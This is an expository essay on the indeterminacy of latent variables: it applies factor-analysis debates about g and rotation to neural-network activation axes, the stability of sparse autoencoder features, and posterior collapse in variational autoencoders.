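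Two variables can be related one way across people and the opposite way within one person. Faster typists often make fewer errors, because skill improves both speed and accuracy, but when one typist speeds up, errors usually increase. A factor of typing skill could fit the differences between typists perfectly and still give the wrong sign for the relation between speed and errors within one typist.

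The four-test model supports the claim that people who differ by one unit in g differ, on average, by .7 on test 2, but not the claim that Ben scored 1.1 on test 2 because of something called g operating in his head. To make the second claim, psychologists need repeated measurements of the same person or a model of how that person solves the items.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that this separation cannot hold, because a latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. The objection has force because, if the difference in g between Anna and David causes the difference in their scores, then Anna's scores should change if her g fell to David's level, and that is a claim about Anna. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. Defenders of causal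 factors therefore have to say how a person's scores would change if the factor changed, and experiments can partly check their answer.

### One hidden factor or many constructed ones

Realists also speak of *the* factor, although two different sets of scores, A and B, constructed with coin tosses, both satisfied the four-test model. In 1996 *Multivariate Behavioral Research* devoted a special issue to this problem, with a target article by Michael Maraun.

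Maraun argued that the model's equations supply the criterion for calling a variable a common factor of certain tests, so any variable that satisfies them is one. On this view, sets A and B both qualify, and the question of which is the true g has no answer. Bartholomew held instead that there is a single factor whose value is uncertain. Maraun thought this view confused the mathematical criterion with metaphors from outside the model, such as a hidden source beneath the scores.

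The equation x² = 4 illustrates his point. Both 2 and −2 solve it, so there is no single true solution to be uncertain about. But if x is the side of a square field with an area of 4, only 2 works, because the length of a side must be positive and the equation doesn't require that of x.

A realist can reply to Maraun in the same way. Someone who posits a common factor usually means a cause of the scores, and this excludes Set A as it was constructed, since coins tossed after a test can't have affected the scores. Peeters describes the commentaries as often sharply conflicting, and one commentator, William Rozeboom, denied that the problem was a linguistic confusion. The realist's reply gives "the true factor" a clear meaning, but Maraun is right about what the equations alone can establish. Ben's true g could still be 1.33, as in Set A, or .40, as in Set B, and a good fit doesn't show that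 such a cause exists.

### Which claims survive

The philosopher Kent Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, finds that replacing one valid set of scores with another does not change the number of factors, their means and standard deviations, the loadings, or the correlations among the tests, common factors and unique factors. He adds that rotation changes more than such a replacement does, and that Thomson's model changes all of these properties.

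| Claim | Other factor scores | Other rotations | Thomson's bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are m common factors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| Test 1 has a certain loading | Unchanged | Changed | Changed |
| Ben has more of the factor than Anna | Changed | Changed | Changed |

Versions of the factor can also differ in the shape of their distributions. In Johnson's example, the undetermined part of the factor is symmetric in one version and skewed in another. The skewed version suggests that a small group of people has an exceptional amount of the ability. A school could not tell from the correlations whether it had such a group. But if it assumed that g and the unique factors are independent, rather than merely uncorrelated, normally distributed test scores would rule out a skewed g.

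Chebyshev's inequality holds for any variable with a finite variance, so it applies even when the distribution is unknown. It implies that at least 95% of people have a factor value within 4.47 standard deviations of their estimate. In the four-test example, this gives a margin of 2.08 on either side, compared with .91 under a normal distribution. Johnson also warns that two groups could have the same correlations and loadings even though the factor differs between them in ways the tests can't detect.

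Another philosopher, John Norton, argues that when rival theories differ only in a part that can't be observed, we should treat that part as a fiction. Johnson replies that factor analysis needs its undetermined part. The regression estimate alone leaves the tests' unique parts correlated, so it no longer explains the correlations among the tests as the effect of a common cause. Including the undetermined part preserves that explanation but gives a worse account of individual scores. An analyst who wants only predictions should keep the estimate and drop the factor. This supports Revelle's practice but leaves instrumentalists with no reason to prefer factors over components.

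Peeters proposes a "pragmatist-realist" position. When the factor model adequately describes how the data arose and the factor scores are well determined, he thinks we are justified in believing that the factor is real, whether or not anyone can name it. This answers the problem of non-unique scores, because all the valid sets of scores converge with enough tests. It is less convincing about causes, because with enough tests the sum of all of Thomson's elements would also be perfectly determined, even though it combines many separate things. A single table of correlations can't settle whether the model describes how the data arose, which is the point in dispute.

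### Effects in proportion to the loadings

Experiments can help because they can test the predictions that follow from a causal interpretation. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, calls a factor structural if earlier events affect the test scores only through the factor and the scores have no effect on anything later. He and Stijn Vansteelandt published a test of this condition in 2022.

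Suppose a school randomly assigns some pupils to a treatment. If the treatment changes only g, and raises it by Δ on average, the average effect on test i is

λ_i × Δ

Δ is unknown, but dividing the effect on each test by that test's loading must give the same number for every test. Checking this condition therefore requires no factor scores, and indeterminacy does not affect it.

| Test | Loading | Treatment 1: effect | Effect ÷ loading | Treatment 2: effect | Effect ÷ loading |
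|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | .32 | .40 | .32 | .40 |
| 2 | .7 | .28 | .40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .6 | .24 | .40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | .5 | .20 | .40 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 passes, with a Δ of .40. Treatment 2 fails because it improved test 1 by some route other than g, as coaching on that type of question would.

Passing the proportionality test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 200 pupils in each group, the gap of .12 between the effects on tests 1 and 4 has a standard error of about .11, so the school could hardly tell proportional effects from equal ones. The effects could also be proportional under Thomson's theory. If better nutrition raised all of his elements by the same amount, each test's standardised gain would be proportional to √p_i, which is its loading. The proportionality test can therefore rule out a single common route for a given treatment, but it can't show that the route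 is a single thing.

If life satisfaction is a single factor and affects people's risk of death, those who die should differ from survivors on each questionnaire item in proportion to its loading. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five items, and one factor explains much of what they share. Among 12,998 Americans with an average age of 66, the most satisfied third were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as the least satisfied third. The ratio was 0.72 for the item "I am satisfied with my life" but 0.98 for "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". VanderWeele's test rejected a single structural factor, with a chi-square of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹).

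He concludes that no single underlying variable corresponds to the five items, although their total may still be a reasonable summary. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports, because a real factor could exist even if one item were also related to mortality independently of that factor, for example because regrets change with age or illness. The result does refute the claim that the five items are interchangeable indicators of one cause.

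### Two causes that look like one factor

In 2023 VanderWeele and Charles Batty showed that even the number of causes can be unclear if researchers measure everyone only once. They considered two factors, each with its own set of items, where at least one factor affects the other. Over time, the items often end up with correlations that a single factor can explain.

As a simplified example, suppose anxiety and depression start out uncorrelated, with equal variances, and each month a person's level of either one becomes .5 times its own previous level plus .3 times the other's. The sum of the two then shrinks to .8 of its value every month, while the difference shrinks to .2. The correlation between anxiety and depression is therefore .88 after one month and .99 after two. A researcher who tests people at that point will find one factor, although anxiety and depression are two conditions that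 a doctor could treat separately.

If new, independent influences of equal strength act on anxiety and depression every month, the correlation instead settles at about .45, and one-time data could still reveal two correlated factors. So the two factors can merge, but they don't always. VanderWeele notes that analyses of anxiety and depression items do suggest a single factor, and that considerable evidence shows each condition causes the other. He goes too far in saying that researchers "essentially learn nothing" from finding one factor in such cases, since that finding would at least count against two unrelated conditions. But to tell a single condition from two that cause each other, researchers would need to follow people over time to see whether changes in anxiety come before changes in depression, or treat one condition and check whether the items for the other lag behind.

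Researchers can also make the opposite error and take two factors for two variables when there is only one. VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people answering six items that measured one variable with loadings of .9. Three items could not register values much below average, and three could not register values much above it. A one-factor model fitted very poorly, while a two-factor model fitted well (p = .88). Optimism questionnaires, which mix positive and negative statements, usually produce two factors, and some researchers have concluded that optimism and pessimism are independent traits. VanderWeele suggests that the limited range of the items may explain the two factors. Disagreeing strongly with "I rarely count on good things happening to me" rules out pessimism but doesn't show how optimistic someone is.

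### Whether the name is right

Peeters warns against the nominal fallacy, the belief that naming a factor explains it or shows that it exists. Analysts usually name a factor from the tests with high loadings, and the same loadings often suit several names. Kent Johnson imagines four tasks in which people mentally rotate objects, so "mental rotation" is a natural name for their common factor. If a fifth task asks people to work out where they are in a town from a list of directions, the common factor of all five tasks might be the same ability or a broader spatial reasoning ability. Johnson doubts that such questions always have an answer.

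Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a strict standard for naming a factor. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test scores. Revelle's mixed scale of household activities correlates .74 with gender, but by this standard it is a valid measure of gender only if gender causes the answers. A high correlation with an established intelligence test can't justify the name "intelligence" either, because both tests might depend heavily on reading.

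Researchers can check a factor's name by choosing treatments that ought to affect the named ability but not its rivals. Suppose the school calls its factor "reasoning" and randomly gives half the pupils a month of reading lessons with no practice in reasoning. Gains of .32, .28, .24 and .20 would pass VanderWeele's test and support a common cause, but they would also suggest the school had been measuring reading.

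## Choosing axes inside a neural network

Psychologists can measure a person's reasoning ability only through answers to test questions. Researchers can read every number an artificial neural network computes, but they still have to choose the axes that describe those numbers.

### Directions in the activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers.

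Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, researchers first hoped that each neuron, the unit behind a single activation, would stand for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore began to look for directions, meaning weighted sums of activations that are large when the text involves a particular concept. One simple method subtracts the average activations over gloomy sentences from the average over cheerful ones, which gives a candidate direction for mood.

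### Rotating one layer and undoing it in the next

Suppose a layer produces the activations 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer adds them with weights 2 and 1. Its output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If we replace the activations with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, we get 2.83 and 1.41. The same change turns the weights into 2.12 and 0.71, and the output is still 2.12 × 2.83 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 7.

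In general, let x be the input, A the weights that produce the activations h = Ax, and B the weights of the next layer. For any orthogonal matrix T,

(BT)(T′A)x = BAx

A network with weights T′A and BT therefore computes the same function as one with weights A and B, although its activations are different. The algebra is the same as for rotated loadings and factors. In lecture slides at the University of Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, notes that this indeterminacy is a problem for anyone who wants to find the true causal factors. His example is psychologists who hoped to find the independent factors of intelligence in test scores.

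Modern language models are transformers, which have this freedom in particular places. One is the attention head, which sets how much each token draws on the others. It computes two lists of numbers per token, a query and a key, and uses only the dot products of queries with keys, so applying the same rotation to both changes nothing. Another is the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026) describes an exact symmetry there, provided that the same rotation enters every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the first layer to the output. The symmetry requires RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root mean square, a quantity that rotation leaves unchanged.

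### What singles out the axes

Functions that act on one activation at a time break the rotational symmetry. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only changes we can make to a ReLU layer without affecting the network's output are minor ones, such as reordering the neurons or doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights.

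The residual stream can also lose its rotational symmetry. LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the activations from each one and multiplies each by its own gain. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that, for both operations, rotating the activations first generally gives a different result from rotating them afterward.

Training can also make particular axes special, though this cause is less obvious. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and if it starts from rotated weights, it ends with a rotated copy of the same solution. The popular Adam algorithm instead divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), the two components of Adam's first step are equal in size, and the step points 8° away from the plain gradient descent step. If the axes were rotated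 so that the same gradient became (5, 0), the two steps would point in the same direction.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect by training twin transformers on a small arithmetic task. The twins computed the same function at the start, but he had rotated the queries and keys of one. For comparison, he trained a second pair that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million. With Adam, the rotated twins separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed ones, and their query–key products were 56% apart at the end of training. With plain gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses a single scale for all the weights, the rotated twins separated no more than the perturbed ones.

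A second study, on a larger model, supports this result. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation of its parameters.

Adam is sensitive to the choice of coordinates even when that choice makes no difference to the function. The coordinates therefore affect which of many equivalent or near-equivalent solutions training reaches, but this doesn't make any individual coordinate meaningful.

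### Sparse autoencoders

Most work on finding meaningful directions now relies on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of latents, only a few of them active at once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the computation in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
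ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations h into latents z. The function σ sets most latents to zero and leaves none negative. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as ĥ. Each column of W_dec is a direction that researchers call a feature, and the b's are constants. In the basic version, training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ_j z_j

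The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity of the latents, with strength α. The columns of W_dec have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

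The columns of W_dec resemble factor loadings, and the latents resemble factor scores. The analogy with Thurstone's simple structure is close but inexact, and it is an interpretation, not part of the method's definition. Thurstone wanted each test to load on few factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives each token nonzero values on few latents. This pattern is nearer to the "radial streaks" in his plots, which Rohe and Zeng read as a sign of non-normal factors. With 64 active latents out of 16,384, a typical latent is zero for more than 99% of tokens. There are also far more latents than activations, while factor analysis needs fewer factors than tests.

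### Points on a cross and points on a circle

Suppose every token's activations lie on one of two perpendicular lines in a plane of the activation space, at distance 1 from the origin. If the features point along the lines, each token needs one latent with a value of 1. If we turn the features by an angle θ, each token needs two latents, with values cos θ and sin θ, and the penalty rises.

Now suppose the tokens are spread evenly round a circle of radius 1. Each token then costs the sum of the absolute values of its two coordinates, and the average of that sum is 4/π whichever way the axes point. (Latents can't be negative, so each axis needs two features, one for each direction, but this doesn't change the costs.)

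| Turn of the axes | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per token, points on a cross | 1 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Cost per token, points on a circle | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The penalty identifies the right axes for the cross, but it favors none for the circle, where the axes depend on the random starting weights. Adding features lowers the circle's penalty, to 1.05 per token with eight evenly spaced directions and 1.01 with sixteen, but rotating the whole set still doesn't change the penalty. Circles also occur in practice, and Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of latents in GPT-2 that arranges the names of the weekdays in a cycle.

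A sparsity penalty can also favour axes that a person would not choose. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents could describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with nine latents can instead give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each contributes a length of 1, the penalty is 2 for the separate latents but only √2 ≈ 1.41 for the combined one. The penalty therefore favours "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

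### One rotation between two models

Independently trained copies of a network start from different random weights, so they need not use the same axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that their residual streams differ by a single rotation. He tested this on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to check sequences of brackets, and on nine public copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and 512 activations per token.

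He trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the activations of another. The score is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. Then he ran the same text through both copies, fitted the one orthogonal matrix that brings the second copy's activations closest to the first's (a Procrustes rotation), and applied the autoencoder again. The ranges are for different points in the network:

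| Activations from another copy | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | −1.53 to −.58 | −2.11 to .75 |
| After one rotation | .97 to .99 | .85 to .99 |

The fitted rotations for Pythia looked like random rotations. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for random ones.

The recovery is impressive, but explained variance is a lenient test. In the bracket model, McCann's autoencoders also scored .94 to .98 on random normal noise with the same means and covariances as the real activations. A rotation that lined up only the covariances of two copies could therefore score almost as well as one that lined up their features. A stricter test is whether individual latents are active on the same tokens in both copies. For Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from .01–.08 to .25–.44, still far below the value near 1 that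 identical features would give.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When he trained separate autoencoders on each Pythia copy, their decoder columns matched without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of .91 to .93 (1 means the same direction). Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about .04. He concludes that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated axes. But an autoencoder reconstructs its input in the input's own axes, so a random rotation should have turned the decoder columns too. The autoencoders may have started from the same random columns and moved little during training, which would explain the match.

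The rotation also matches the models' activations better than their weights. The weights of two copies of the bracket model still differed by more than 200 times his threshold for equality under every rotation he tried. He is one independent researcher, and both models are tiny by current standards. In his summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he asks for scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random. He would consider his account refuted if a rotation failed to improve the scores for a pair of models with 10 billion or more parameters.

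### Training the same autoencoder twice

The axes can vary even when the network stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, not a list of what the model uses.

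Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, to see which features recur across runs. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if some feature there had a cosine of at least .7 with it. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

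Unstable features also tended to lie in the same part of the activation space from run to run, although the features themselves differed. The main directions of one run's unstable features described other runs' unstable features almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret the differing features as different axes for a shared subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a subspace that large contains about 60% of the squared length of any random direction,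 so some of the overlap between runs is automatic. They accept that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Longer training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more:

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | .833 | 81% | 0.3% |
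| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | .884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | .892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The basic penalty gives the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report the opposite ranking. They match the features of two runs one to one and average the absolute cosines of the pairs. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders and a close relative had the highest averages of the seven types compared, at about .80. The basic penalty did worse, partly because it left many rarely active features that matched poorly. The disagreement probably comes from the measure and the settings. An average cosine isn't a percentage of shared features, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that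 gave the highest consistency for each type.

Features also varied widely around that average. The rarest had an average cosine of .51 with their partners, and the most frequent had .96. When a language model wrote explanations of paired features, the explanations were rated 8.3 out of 10 for similarity in the best-matched pairs and 1.7 in the worst. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that even stable features with similar explanations can misrepresent the network. Plausible explanations are even weaker evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the features recurred, yet automatic explanations of them could score well.

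### When sparse features are unique

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer on when features are unique. Suppose every list of activations is an exact combination of at most k features, and two different combinations of at most k features never produce the same list. With enough suitable data, the features are then unique apart from their order and scale, even if they outnumber the activations.

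In practice, training sets are far smaller than the one the guarantee assumes. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the theorem's data set contains about 10³⁶³ combinations, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. A much smaller set may be enough, but they treat high consistency as evidence of uniqueness, not proof.

The theorem also helps explain the plane in the artificial data, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't use it for this. Any point in a plane is a combination of many different pairs of features in that plane, so different combinations produce the same activations, which violates the second condition.

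Uniqueness also depends on the number of latents, much as a rotation depends on the number of factors. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones well (.95 on their measure), but two runs matched each other less well (.77), because several latents could represent the same true feature and the selection varied between runs. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the scores fell to .75 and .60.

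### Dictionaries of different sizes

Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so researchers have to choose an autoencoder's number of latents. Leask and colleagues asked whether any choice gives canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

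Their first method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Inserting a latent that had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one was missing information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent autoencoder had cosine similarities of only about .3 with it. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match. Other latents in the larger autoencoder duplicated latents in the smaller one or combined several of them, as in the "blue square" example.

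For the second method, Leask and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on the decoder columns of a large one. The small autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the large one's 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Thurstone did something similar when he extracted a general factor from the correlations among his group factors, though they do not draw the comparison.

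The small autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the large one's features, and the other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The parts are still informative, since a language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives canonical units and advise researchers to try several sizes for the task at hand. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

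### Which classical routes remain open

Applying the older results on unique rotations to activations goes beyond what these papers claim, but it shows where more evidence might come from.

Non-normality is much easier to exploit in a neural network than in mental testing. The standard error of a kurtosis is .35 for 200 people, but would be about .00015 for a billion independent tokens, the number on which Gerasimov and colleagues trained each autoencoder. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real error is larger, but sampling error is no longer the main obstacle. The main obstacle is that independent component analysis assumes independent factors, while concepts in language are correlated. Text about Einstein, for example, is more likely than other text to mention physics, so the analysis could mix the two concepts up. The method also finds at most as many factors as there are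 activations.

A researcher who can write the network's inputs can create known zeros. For example, sentences that never mention colour should have a value of zero on a colour feature. But the researcher has to name the concept in advance, and the sentences must not differ in any other way. If all the cheerful sentences are also short, the direction for mood will partly measure length.

Cattell's method could compare different kinds of text, such as news and computer code, instead of groups of people. It assumes equal loadings, which is more plausible for one network with fixed weights than for two groups of people. It also assumes uncorrelated factors, which is as doubtful here as assuming independent ones. Song and colleagues list changes in the training data among the sources of variation they did not test.

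Unlike mental tests, neural networks can also supply their own axes. Applying the ReLU along rotated axes would compute a different function, so the axes of a ReLU layer are fixed. But these axes are the individual neurons, and researchers began searching for other directions because neurons mix unrelated concepts. Koopmans and Reiersøl's warning applies here, since an assumption can give a unique answer that isn't useful.

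Researchers can also change the activations along a chosen direction and see what happens to the output. If moving along one direction in a plane changes the model's predictions and moving at right angles to it does nothing, that is good evidence for where to put the axes. If every direction in the plane has the same effect, as might be expected when the activations form a circle, the experiment shows that the network uses the plane but gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes within it.

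## Inferring latent variables with a neural network

Factor analysis and neural networks might share open questions besides rotation. Factor scores stay uncertain even after the analyst has fixed the rotation, because the analyst has to infer each person's value from its effects. Some networks also have hidden variables that are modeled as causes of the data and have to be inferred. But a language model's activations are calculated, so anyone with the network can read them.

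### The factor model as a generative network

*Representation Learning* (2019) describes factor analysis as a decoder and an encoder. The decoder turns factors into data through x = Λξ + ε, and the encoder gives the distribution of the factors given x. For the four tests, the decoder draws a value of g, multiplies it by .8, .7, .6 and .5, and adds noise. The encoder takes four scores and returns a normal distribution for g, whose mean is the regression estimate and whose variance is .216. The model is a network with one hidden layer, and its outputs are the measured variables.

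If a deep network replaces the multiplication by Λ, the encoder usually has no exact formula. A variational autoencoder therefore trains a second network to approximate it. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the method as learning the latent-variable model and its inference model together. For each input and each latent variable (latent for short), the encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program draws z = μ + σ × (a standard normal random number), and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from z. Training maximises

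average log p(x | z) − KL

where the first term rewards good reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, here a standard normal. For one latent it is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and the two are equal when the encoder gives the exact posterior distribution.

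With a linear decoder and equal noise on every output, the model becomes probabilistic principal components analysis, which Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Factor Analysis, Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis, Variational Inference, and Variational Autoencoder*, treat as a special case of factor analysis. Its likelihood does not determine the rotation, but Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, prove that a linear variational autoencoder does. Its encoder models the latents as uncorrelated given the input, which is exactly true only when they align with the principal component directions.

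The six-test example meets their conditions, since every test has a unique variance of .42. The autoencoder would learn the general factor and contrast rather than the two group factors. The group factors are uncorrelated overall but correlate −.58 given the scores. The encoder can't represent that correlation, so the bound is .21 lower with the group factors. A psychologist could mistake this result for evidence of general ability, although it comes from an assumption about the encoder made for convenience. With a nonlinear decoder, the latents are even less determined. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) notes that deep latent-variable models are in general not identified without further constraints.

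### When a latent carries no information

Variational autoencoders often suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for some latents whatever the input is. The decoder then makes no use of those latents, and their values carry no information about the data.

Peeters argues that posterior collapse is factor indeterminacy under another name. In the factor model the posterior variance of a single latent is 1/(1 + S), or 1 − ρ². When ρ² falls to 0, the posterior has the prior's variance of 1, and its mean is 0 for everyone. Suppose one latent influences every output with a loading of .1:

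| Outputs | Posterior variance | ρ² | Minimum correlation | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .961 | .039 | −.92 | .02 |
| 400 | .198 | .802 | .60 | .81 |
| 4,000 | .024 | .976 | .95 | 1.86 |

With four outputs, the latent variable has almost collapsed. The estimates have a standard deviation of .20, so the encoder gives nearly everybody about the same score. Two valid sets of scores can be almost exact opposites. With 4,000 outputs, each just as weak, the scores are nearly determined, as expected from Peeters's limit theorem.

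Peeters infers that analysts should not discard weak loadings. If a penalty on the loadings kept only 400 of the 4,000 outputs, ρ² would drop from .976 to .802. He therefore prefers to estimate all the loadings and then rotate them towards simple structure, which makes them easier to interpret without losing information.

### Why latents collapse in practice

The factor model has an exact posterior and needs no approximate training objective. Peeters concludes that collapse is a general feature of deep generative models and not a product of how people train them. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) support part of this in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, where they prove that a posterior equals the prior if and only if the probability of the data is the same for every value of the latent. By Bayes's rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times that probability,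 so it equals the prior only if the probability is constant.

Their main example also shows a gap in Peeters's argument. They fit data from two well-separated clusters with a flexible model in which a latent label selects one of two components. The label is informative if each component produces one cluster, but it has collapsed if both components produce the whole data set. Both solutions reach the same maximum likelihood, so the number of outputs can't explain the difference.

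Other researchers attribute collapse to the KL term, which is smallest when the encoder returns the prior. Many of them raise its weight gradually from 0 to 1 during training, but Lucas and colleagues found that collapse typically returned once the weight reached 1. They showed that in the linear model, the bound has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. They trace collapse to the decoder's noise variance. If it is too large, the model fits a pattern in the data as noise, and a solution that ignores the latent variable becomes stable.

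In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this to nonlinear networks with normally distributed noise. They derive that all the latents collapse when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. In artificial data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term fell to zero at a noise variance of 1, as predicted.

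The linear model connects this threshold with Peeters's account, though neither paper makes the connection. With equal loadings, the posterior variance is the noise variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. For the four weak outputs this is .99/1.03 = .961. The posterior variance reaches 1, which is complete collapse, exactly when the noise variance equals the eigenvalue. Adding outputs lowers the posterior variance because it raises the eigenvalue, to 4.99 for 400 outputs and 40.99 for 4,000.

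A researcher can still cause collapse when the data contain plenty of information. The 400 outputs can determine the latent with a ρ² of .80, but suppose the researcher fixes the noise variance at 1 and multiplies the KL term by 6, a common kind of adjustment. Lucas and colleagues point out that this weight has the same effect as raising the noise variance, here to 6. The latent collapses because 6 exceeds 4.99. Lowering the weight below 4.99 would prevent this without adding outputs.

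Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, attributes the collapse of latents more to training. The KL term pushes σ towards 1, while the reconstruction term pushes it down, because noise in the latent makes inputs harder to rebuild. If the reconstruction term's push fades faster as σ approaches 1, a latent whose σ gets close to 1 stays there. The sampling noise also hides part of the encoder's signal from the decoder, so losing the latent worsens reconstruction only slightly. Demisse's remedy feeds the decoder less noise than the KL term assumes. It reduced collapsed latents from 16 to 1 on images of handwritten digits and from 13 to 0 on handwritten characters.

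These results are evidence that training causes some collapse, because the data stayed the same. The evidence is weaker if the count depends on σ, since the remedy pulls every latent's σ towards a common value. The modified objective also under-penalises the information the latents carry, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Demisse accepts that some collapse is unavoidable, for instance when the network has more latents than the images have independent features.

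Peeters correctly describes a collapsed posterior as the case ρ² = 0, but his explanation of why trained networks end up there is less convincing. The four weak outputs contain almost no information about their latent, so a training method that made the latent look active would only hide the uncertainty. But when a latent collapses in a network with thousands of outputs, researchers should check the noise variance and the training before attributing the collapse to the data.

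### Stacking generative layers

Deep generative models often stack latent variables in layers, where each layer generates the one below it and the lowest generates the data. Peeters calls Schmid and Leiman's 1957 hierarchy of abilities the first generative deep learner, although its layers are linear and so combine into a single linear map.

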